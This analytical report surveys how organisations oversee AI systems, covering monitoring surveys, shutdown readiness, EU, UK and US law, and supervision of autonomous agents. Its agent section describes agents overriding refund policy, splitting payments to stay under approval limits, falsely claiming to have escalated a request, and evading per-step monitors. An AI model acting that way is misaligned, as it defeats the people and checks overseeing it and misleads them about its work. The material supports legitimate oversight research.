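The banks that measured their controls tracked hit rates, escalations and error detection. A count of escalations has the same weakness as the override rate. Error detection is more informative if the bank planted the errors. The study reported how many banks measure their reviewers but did not report how many errors the reviewers caught.

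### Can organisations stop a system?

Monitoring is of little use if nobody can switch off a system that has gone wrong. ISACA's *The AI security gap* reports that only 12% of respondents worldwide said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, so the true share with a regularly tested process could be anywhere from 12% to 51%.

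Respondents knew even less about how long a shutdown would take. 32% believed they could halt an AI system within an hour of a security incident, 7% thought it would take longer and 56% did not know. In Europe, 59% did not know, and 21% believed they could halt one within half an hour. ISACA infers in its European press release that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour.

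That inference assumes that an organisation can't stop a system quickly if the respondent doesn't know whether it can. A privacy officer may not know that the engineer on call could turn off a chatbot in five minutes. Worldwide, the share of organisations that could stop a system within an hour might be as low as 32% or as high as 88%. Among respondents who gave a time, 82% thought an hour would be enough. Not knowing is still a problem, because someone who finds a serious fault at night will lose time finding out who can stop the system.

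In the FT Longitude survey, 42% of banks lacked defined kill switches for models that cross preset limits, so up to 58% had them. This is far higher than ISACA's 12%, but banks could count an untested switch, while ISACA's figure includes only organisations with both a document and regular tests. Banks may also be better prepared than other organisations. The surveys do not show how much each factor contributes to the difference.

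### Plans and forecasts

Several of the most striking results describe organisations' plans. Plumb's 56% includes companies that already let agents make some production changes without review and those working to allow this within a year. Among VentureBeat's respondents with agents, 32% already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or tasks, 24% were building towards it and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future.

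In July, only 20% had expected to keep human review. VentureBeat calls the increase statistically significant, but a significance test accounts only for chance, not for other differences between the separate groups of volunteers in each survey. More of the August respondents had the final say on AI purchases (53%, compared with 44% in July). That difference cannot explain the whole change, because the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61% among these buyers alone. The surveys still do not show what happened at companies outside VentureBeat's audience. About 118 of the 140 August respondents had agents, so even with a random sample, the August figure of 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

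Spending plans suggest that companies will use more software. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* describes a survey by OneTrust, another governance vendor, in which 98% of respondents planned to increase their budgets for AI governance technology in the next financial year. Only 11% of VentureBeat's readers expected no increase in their reliability budget. But these figures count a company that plans to spend 1% more the same as one that plans to double its budget.

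OneTrust's survey also shows that companies can define their own controls loosely. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisation encourages the use of AI agents with defined governance and oversight, and another 40% said theirs does so while those controls are still developing. Nearly half reported at least one incident in the past year in which an AI system or agent took an unapproved action. About three-quarters were confident they could carry out the governance activities in the survey, but only 5% said coordination and accountability were defined across the whole life of an AI system.

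### Why the figures conflict

Small changes in wording can produce very different answers from the same respondents. In Gradient Flow's survey, 65% said their organisation trains employees every year in the safe development and use of AI, but only 22% reported regular AI literacy training in a separate question on governance practices. Among technical leaders, the figures were 62% and 8%. Gradient Flow warns that yes-or-no questions like the first cannot show how good the training is. Respondents may answer yes because of a short annual video, but not think of it when they see "regular AI literacy training" in a list.

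Respondents also have to guess about work they don't do themselves. In the same survey, 55% of technical leaders said their organisation monitors production systems, compared with an implied figure of about 43% among everyone else. The leaders may work at better-run companies, know about monitoring that others don't see, or overstate work they are responsible for. The only way to tell would be to check the answers against each organisation's records.

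Vendors also influence survey findings through the questions they ask and the results they emphasise. ModelOp sells governance platforms and reports that demand for them has surged. Zapier sells software that pauses a workflow for approval at chosen points. Gillespie concludes that executives who require approval wherever feasible do not get better output than those who reserve it for high-stakes work, but the published results include no measure of output quality for either group. A vendor's percentages can be accurate despite its commercial interest, but its conclusions call for more caution.

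All of these surveys count respondents or organisations, and some organisations use far more AI than others. In the UK survey, the 10 firms with the most AI systems accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of those that firms rated most important. The share of firms that monitor their systems well could therefore be much higher or lower than the share of important systems that are well monitored. For example, if only those 10 firms monitored their systems well, most of the important systems would be well monitored even though few firms were doing it.

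### Do organisations with more controls get better results?

In Zapier's survey, 49% of executives whose organisations had experienced AI-related problems said their workplace had too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of the other executives. This difference does not show that oversight causes problems.

Gillespie offers two explanations. Overloaded reviewers may approve work without checking it, or companies that watch AI closely may notice more problems. The problems could also come first, if a company adds approvals after something has gone wrong. In addition, "too much" is an opinion about oversight, not a measure of how much there is.

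Companies that use more AI may have both more controls and more problems. This invented example of 200 companies shows how misleading the result can be.

| | Strict approval: companies | Strict approval: had a problem | No strict approval: companies | No strict approval: had a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of AI | 80 | 36 (45%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Light users of AI | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
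| All companies | 100 | 37 (37%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Strict approval reduces problems among both heavy and light users. But companies with strict approval have almost twice as many problems overall, because most of them are heavy users. A survey that reported only the totals would make a useful control look harmful.

The same kind of error can make a useless control look effective. If wealthy companies buy monitoring tools and also hire better engineers, they may have fewer failures because of the engineers. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing companies of similar size that use similar amounts of AI, but they can't adjust for differences that nobody measured.

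In VentureBeat's survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before release said that, within the previous 12 months, an agent or language-model feature that had passed those tests caused a failure that customers noticed. There is no comparable figure for organisations that don't test, so this result doesn't show that testing is useless. A company with 100 releases also has many more chances to report at least one failure than a company with two.

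Random assignment would give a better answer, as it did in the MASAI breast-screening trial. For example, a bank could introduce a new review procedure at a randomly chosen half of its branches, then compare errors between the two halves. None of the surveys here used random assignment.

### Written rules are more common than working checks

Comparing answers within one survey is more reliable than comparing across surveys, because the same people answered both questions about the same organisations. In four of the surveys, more respondents reported having a written policy than reported having a check or test that runs after deployment.

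| Survey | Written policy | Check or test in operation |
|---|---|---|
| White & Case | AI-specific use policy: 48% | Tools that monitor AI systems: 16% |
| Gradient Flow | AI use policy: 75% | Monitoring of production systems: 48% |
| IT-Online | AI model risk policy: up to 74% | Real-time drift monitoring: 19% |
| ISACA | Formal, comprehensive AI policy: 38% | Documented shutdown process, tested regularly: 12% |

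The UK survey fits the same pattern. In it, 94% of respondents had firm-wide policies, principles or standards, while continuous monitoring was less common than controls before launch. The size of the gap is uncertain because an executive is more likely to know about a policy that every employee has to sign than about a script that checks for drift every night, and because some companies have a policy but no system in production yet. But the gap appears in surveys by regulators, a law firm, a professional association and software vendors, so it is hard to attribute to one sponsor or question.

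The surveys also suggest that many organisations require human approval before their AI systems take many actions, while many others let the systems act first, at least for some tasks. There is no reliable percentage for either group, and no basis for estimating how many organisations use only people, only tools or both.

To measure the mix, a survey would have to ask about one named system at a time. It could ask how many outputs the system produced last month, how many of them a person checked before or after they took effect, and which measures software computed. It could also ask when someone last planted an error to test whether the people or the software would find it. Respondents could look up most of these answers in their records instead of guessing.

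## What does the law require of people and of tools?

The law restricts how some organisations can combine human reviewers and software. The EU's AI Act, data protection law in the EU and the UK, and a California statute on health insurance bind the organisations they cover. US bank regulators and a hospital accreditor have issued non-binding guidance, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard. The last two columns of the table contain interpretations of each text.

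| Rule | Status | What it demands | Could software alone satisfy it? | Could people alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | A system that people can oversee | No | No, because the system needs suitable controls |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Automatic logs | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Binding from 2027 or 2028 | Competent overseers, monitoring and stored logs | No | No, because of the logs |
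| AI Act, Article 72 | Binding, but its start date is unclear | A monitoring plan, and systematic collection and analysis of data | No, someone must write the plan | Perhaps, for a system with few cases |
| EU data protection law | Binding | A person's real involvement in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Only under an exception | Yes |
| UK data protection law | Binding | Safeguards where nobody is meaningfully involved | No, a person must be available on request | Yes |
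| US guidance on banks' models | Guidance | Measured performance and challenge by independent experts | No | Unlikely at a large bank |
| US guidance for hospitals | Guidance | Monitoring in proportion to risk | No | Perhaps, at a small hospital |
| California's health insurance law | Binding | A licensed professional's decision and periodic review of the tool | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Documented measurement, audits and management review | No | Perhaps |

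### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers regulated products, such as medical devices. An AI system falls into this second group if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Until December 2027, a European bank that scores loan applicants with AI has no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee the system.

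Many existing systems will stay outside these rules even after those dates. The rules for high-risk systems will apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The same exemption covers new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

This exemption takes little account of drift. The four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed became less accurate even though nobody changed them. If similar systems are on the market before August 2028, their makers could stay exempt by leaving the design unchanged, however much the systems' accuracy falls.

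### What overseers must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* is mainly a rule about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The table applies the article's list of abilities to a bank's loan system.

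| What the overseer must be able to do, where appropriate and proportionate | What it could mean at the bank | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and watch for anomalies | The officer knows that the system misreads irregular income | How many such errors the officer must catch |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The bank warns officers that they may trust the score too much | Whether the warning has to work |
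| Interpret the output correctly | The officer knows what a given score implies about the risk of default | How the bank should test this |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | The officer can approve a loan that the system would refuse | When the officer should do so |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The bank can return to manual decisions | How quickly |

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve every output. A human on the loop could satisfy Article 14.

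The article is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As in serial checking, requiring a second confirmation rejects more false matches but also more true ones. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

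The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Neither article mentions reviewers' time or incentives, although "support" could reasonably include enough time to read a case. A bank that rewards officers for closing cases quickly might therefore comply with the wording and still get poor oversight.

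Neither article explicitly requires tests with seeded errors, even though trained professionals often adopted wrong AI advice in experiments. A bank could argue that Article 14 implies a need for testing, because it requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" and only testing can show whether they can. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a guideline on Article 14 that can help organisations interpret the article but cannot create new legal duties.

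A weaker duty concerning people already applies to every provider and deployer, whatever the risk of their systems. They must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but legislators decided this was too heavy a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

### What the records must show

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, which only software can do. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. These include the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results.

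*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a bank's log may show that an officer approved a refusal at 10:42 but not whether the officer opened the applicant's payslips, so an investigator could not tell whether the officer had reviewed the case or just clicked a button. This interpretation demands more than the wording of Article 12 does, and a court might not accept it.

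Deployers must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months may be too short for a bank's credit-scoring system, since a borrower may default only after a year or two. If the bank has deleted the log by then, it can't compare the score with whether the borrower repaid. But data protection law also prevents the bank from keeping personal data indefinitely.

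### Who has to monitor, and how

Under Article 26, a deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions for use. The article does not set a monitoring frequency, a sample size or a limit for drift, so it gives little guidance to a deployer whose instructions are vague. Workshop participants in NIST AI 800-4 complained of the same lack of guidance.

The duty to act is more specific. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. An organisation can comply only if someone has the power to switch the system off, and few of ISACA's respondents said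 their organisation regularly tested a documented shutdown process.

Banks and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by complying with those rules. This exemption does not mention the separate duty to assign competent overseers, so a bank would still need to find and train them.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect, document and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risks. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and providers must use it to check whether the system still complies with the AI Act. Software can gather most of this data, but a count of crashes will not show whether overseers can still interpret the output, so providers may have to ask the people who use the system.

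The 2026 amendments kept the requirement for a written monitoring plan but removed the binding template. The earlier text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, required the Commission to adopt a template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. The European Parliament and Council say the change gives providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their organisation. It may also make plans harder to compare, because two providers of similar hiring tools could choose different measures.

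Article 72's start date is uncertain. The amendments did not postpone the chapter that contains it, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists the monitoring duty as applicable from that day for some Annex I systems. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, do not apply until 2027 or 2028, so providers seem to have nothing to measure compliance against before then.

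The amendments also make it easier to measure errors by group. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The amendments extend this permission to deployers. The Ontario hospital group could not check for drift by race because it had not collected the data. A European hospital in the same position would now have a clearer legal basis for checking, but the permission does not require it to do so.

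### When is a person's involvement meaningful?

Data protection law applies to individual decisions rather than whole systems. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

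An automated decision still falls under Article 22 if a person merely signs it. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but regulators use them to interpret the law.

In a binding ruling in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a lender information about an applicant, who was then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always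 led to refusal.

The ruling makes it risky for a lender to assume that a loan officer's involvement solves the legal problem. If officers follow the score almost every time, the score may count as the decision. The Court did not say how often officers must override the score for their involvement to be meaningful, and the override rate is a poor measure of review.

The legal test also affects how an organisation can combine people and tools. In serial checking, for example, if the system refuses unflagged applicants and no one looks at their files, those refusals are solely automated. Auditing a random sample a month later may reveal errors, but the refusals are still solely automated because they took effect before anyone reviewed them.

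The UK moved to a more permissive approach on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR took effect. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a framework based on safeguards. A UK lender may therefore let software refuse loans by itself, but the lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the rules remain stricter for sensitive data.

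UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, explains that for human involvement in an employer's decision to be meaningful, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. If software rejects half the applicants for a job and a manager interviews the rest, the manager has had no influence over the rejections.

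The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, is consulting on how to interpret the new law. *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance, covers which decisions the rules apply to. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expects final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code of practice. Ministers could define "meaningful" in further legislation, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises organisations to watch for this.

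A right to human intervention depends on people complaining, so it is not a form of monitoring. If applicants to a UK lender are as reluctant to complain as Cigna expected its patients to be, a person will review few of the lender's automated refusals.

### Banks, hospitals and health insurers in the United States

On 17 April 2026, three US federal agencies revised their guidance on banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) says banks should compare a model's outputs with real outcomes and keep checking whether it performs as expected when customers, products or markets change. They should also have "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. A drift dashboard could support these experts but not replace them.

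The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or engages in unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also applies to models from outside suppliers, even when a supplier keeps its code and data secret.

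SR 26-2 covers AI models but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore use it to plan the monitoring of its credit-scoring model, but not of its customer chatbot or an LLM judge that grades the chatbot. For those excluded systems, the agencies tell banks to rely on their own risk management. KPMG reports that the agencies intend to request information about generative AI and agents. The request was still planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

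US hospitals also rely partly on voluntary guidance. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on using AI responsibly. It recommends that hospitals monitor the quality of AI tools after deployment, in proportion to their risk, and share reports of AI-related safety events confidentially. A hospital could meet much of the guidance with staff feedback and periodic reviews, without buying a monitoring platform.

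When an AI tool is a medical device, federal rules also require hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused. Within 10 working days of learning of the event, they must report a death to the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. This duty applies only after harm has occurred and someone has connected it with the device, so a slow decline in a sepsis model's calibration would not by itself prompt a report.

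California requires a human decision-maker for some health insurance decisions. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, an AI system may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. That reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law also requires insurers to review the tool's performance periodically.

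The statute covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer could not avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its software only matches codes. A doctor who signs 50 denials in 10 seconds could not plausibly have considered each patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time per case, so a regulator would need records of which files the doctor opened and for how long. The statute also doesn't apply to the many employer-funded health plans governed by federal rather than state law.

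### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to control its use of AI. The organisation must decide what to monitor and measure, and how and when to do it, and must keep evidence of the results. It must carry out internal audits, and its senior managers must review the management system at planned intervals. An annex lists controls that include monitoring AI systems in operation and keeping event logs. An organisation may leave out a control if it documents a justification.

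Organisations can pay an outside body to audit and certify them against the standard. The auditor checks whether the organisation has the required processes and follows them. The standard does not set a catch rate, a drift limit or a sample size, so a certified bank could follow its process correctly and still measure the wrong thing.

A certificate also applies only to a stated scope, which may exclude the system a customer cares about. It doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act, because the Act grants a presumption of conformity only for meeting European harmonised standards or official specifications. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier's monitoring works could ask for the catch rate in its latest seeded-error test and an example of a fault that the monitoring found and the supplier then fixed.

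## What changes when the system is an agent that acts by itself?

A credit-scoring model produces one output per applicant, which a loan officer can accept or refuse. An AI agent that handles refunds looks up orders, pays out money and writes to customers, often without human approval. Each task involves many actions, some of which can do harm before anyone reviews them. A series of permitted steps can also lead to a result the company forbids.

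### One refund in six steps

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk with a written refund procedure. The agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks that the order is eligible, pays the refund or escalates the case, and replies.

Suppose an online shop's agent handles 1,000 requests a day, each taking six steps. If staff had to approve every step, they would face 6,000 prompts a day. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that volunteers took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary approval prompt. At that pace, staff would need about 27 hours to answer each day's prompts. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and errors are independent, about 3% of requests will contain at least one wrong step.

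A refund takes effect as soon as the agent pays it, and the shop may never get the money back. Suja Viswesan of IBM described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself, according to DigitalToday's retelling of a CNBC report. The DigitalToday article does not name the company or say how much it lost. It also mentions a drinks maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, leaving hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Tracing harm to an agent can also take time. OpenAI says it identified its own agents as the likely source of a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face about a week after the attack.

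Checking an agent's steps one at a time can miss a fault. If Mohammadi's agent skips the eligibility check but refunds the right amount, the customer gets the same reply as after a proper check. If the shop requires approval for refunds above $200 and the agent pays a $300 refund as two payments of $150, neither payment needs approval.

In an accounting example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent built the file.

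### How often people approve, interrupt or waive

Few financial firms in the UK survey gave their agents broad autonomy, and much of the available data on permission prompts comes from software development. Anthropic has published figures on Claude Code, its coding agent, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

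| What Anthropic measured in Claude Code | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 93% in an earlier article, 97% in August 2026 |
| Plans that users rejected when the agent presented one | 39% |
| Sessions in which newer users let every action run without approval | About 20% |
| The same, for users with 750 sessions behind them | Over 40% |
| Sessions that began with permission checks switched off | 25% |
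| Turns that users with about 10 sessions interrupted | 5% |
| Turns that more experienced users interrupted | About 9% |

A high approval rate, like a low override rate, does not show whether people read what they approve, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people use judgement when they see a whole proposal, although some may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another approach.

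Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in. In this report's terms, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. But many interruptions have little to do with safety. In 17% of them, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

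Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. An AI model classified each action in isolation, so this method could not detect when a series of harmless actions had a harmful result. Almost half the actions were in software engineering, where people can often undo a change, while about one in six actions at the refund desk can move money.

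*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review of agents' actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Does approving actions make people worse at it?

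*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. It is a position paper that draws on automation research and reports no experiment of its own.

The paper argues that a person who delegates a task wants it finished, but also has to judge each step, remember the earlier ones and foresee what might go wrong. Most requests are routine, so people fall into quick, habitual judgements and find it hard to switch to careful reasoning for the rare dangerous one. Because the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it. The paper links this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

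The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Suppose a developer trains an agent using users' approvals as evidence of success. If tired users approve whatever has a short, confident summary, training will favour such summaries, which makes careless approval even easier. OpenAI believes something similar happened when it trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. The paper does not test this hypothesis for agents, and some of its evidence on lost skills comes from developers' accounts of their own work.

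One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes an action that the user must authorise. Following a multi-step plan as it unfolds also demands more attention than reading a page.

An Anthropic experiment, described below, supports the claim about fatigue. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may have occurred because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so make up more of the later results. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how such fatigue would affect an organisation. In its model, sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the system less safe, so the best number to send is below the maximum.

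### Four ways to supervise an agent

The table applies four responses to the refund desk. A company can use all of them together.

| Response | What it catches | What it misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only for costly or irreversible actions | Large wrong refunds, if the reviewer sees how the agent reached them | Small wrong refunds, however many there are | Customers owed large refunds wait for a reviewer |
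| Automatic limits on permissions and spending | Payments above a cap, or to a card that did not pay for the order | Wrong refunds within the limits | Almost none until the agent reaches a limit |
| Software or a second model that watches the sequence | Skipped checks and split payments | Steps missing from its records, and requests whose meaning is unclear | Milliseconds for a simple check, longer if a language model reads the steps |
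| Review of completed tasks | Faults that nobody foresaw, and patterns across cases | Most rare errors, if staff read only a sample | None for customers, but the money has gone |

**Selective approval.** Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. If the shop sends only refunds over $200 to a reviewer, and the reviewer spends 33 seconds on each of 50 a day, approval takes less than half an hour a day.

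Whether that half-hour is useful depends partly on what the reviewer sees. Hossain and colleagues showed each of 80 volunteers one of four approval screens and asked them to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The table leaves out the fourth screen, which added only the exact details of the action to the ordinary prompt.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
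|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, joined into a statement of the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Those who saw the exact details of the action, but no instruction or log, approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, so the details accounted for about as much of the improvement as the instruction and log did. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, because only 20 people saw each screen. The statement did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

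A reviewer can change an agent's action instead of only approving or refusing it. The Singapore Consensus describes an Amazon service that allows this before the agent acts, so a reviewer at the shop could lower a refund instead of refusing it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that tools make it clearer whether an action can be undone, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired.

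Some limits can be applied automatically, without any judgement while the agent runs. The shop's payment system can refuse any refund with no eligibility check on record, and add up all payments on an order before applying the $200 limit. In Mohammadi's tests, a set of fixed rules caught every refund that skipped the check, with no false alarms. The rules also caught every fault of three other types, but none of the remaining two types, including promises that the agent had invented in its reply.

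A spending cap limits losses without preventing them. Suppose the agent normally pays out $50,000 a day and the shop caps the daily total at $60,000. A faulty agent could send $60,000 to the wrong people before the cap stopped it, and customers with valid claims would have to wait. A lower cap would reduce the possible loss but stop the agent on busy days.

How well limits work also depends on who writes them. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written by the participants blocked less overreach than approval of each action or automated review. An organisation should therefore test its rules on past cases before relying on them.

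Hossain and colleagues also built software that records an agent's sequence of actions and tracks which data went into each file, without relying on the agent's own account. It caught 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 harmless cases. When the researchers let it block actions, one agent caused harm in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks instead of 104. The median check took 24 milliseconds.

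The software needed its memory of earlier steps to catch most of the violations that depended on the sequence. It caught 69 of the 80 with a full record of those steps, 51 when part of the record was missing, and 16 with no memory of them. A shop whose agent works across a payment system, a mailbox and an outside courier's website may not have a complete record. The tests used scripted scenarios and two small language models, so the catch rates may differ in real use.

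An LLM judge can also check an agent's sequence of steps if it can see them. Mohammadi first gave a judge only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, but it flagged the matching runs without a fault exactly as often, so it was not detecting the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check every step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

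The test included only 100 correct runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases had a fault, almost half of the judge's flags might be false. The judge also missed most of the invented promises, even though they were in the reply. A smaller model flagged every correct run, so an organisation has to test the model it plans to use.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether most risky actions may go ahead. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot influence it with a persuasive excuse. In its article on building the feature, Anthropic reports that the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. At the refund desk, that rate would mean about 24 false blocks a day. The model also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised,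 though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person.

Reviewers of completed tasks also need the agent's full record. In one test task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer demands a refund so large that it needs approval from the finance department, which has not given it. The agent can fail by telling the customer that it has passed the request to finance when it has sent nothing. A reviewer who read only the conversation would find this reply polite and correct, and would have to check the agent's actions to see the error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly recommends comparing agents' summaries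 with the raw logs.

Reviewers can also group completed refunds by customer or order, which would reveal split payments that look normal individually. This works only if they do it in time to correct the fault before it costs much.

### Should software take over the approving?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The company argues that the approval prompts auto mode replaced gave users little protection, and that software can check every action without tiring.

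Its main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 of the commands that testers approved, and would have allowed only six of those they refused.

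Using both checks, so that either the person or the software could stop a command, would have stopped 943 commands, a catch rate of 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software missed, although about 16 would be expected if the testers and the software missed commands independently. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds almost nothing to this software, at least for commands like these.

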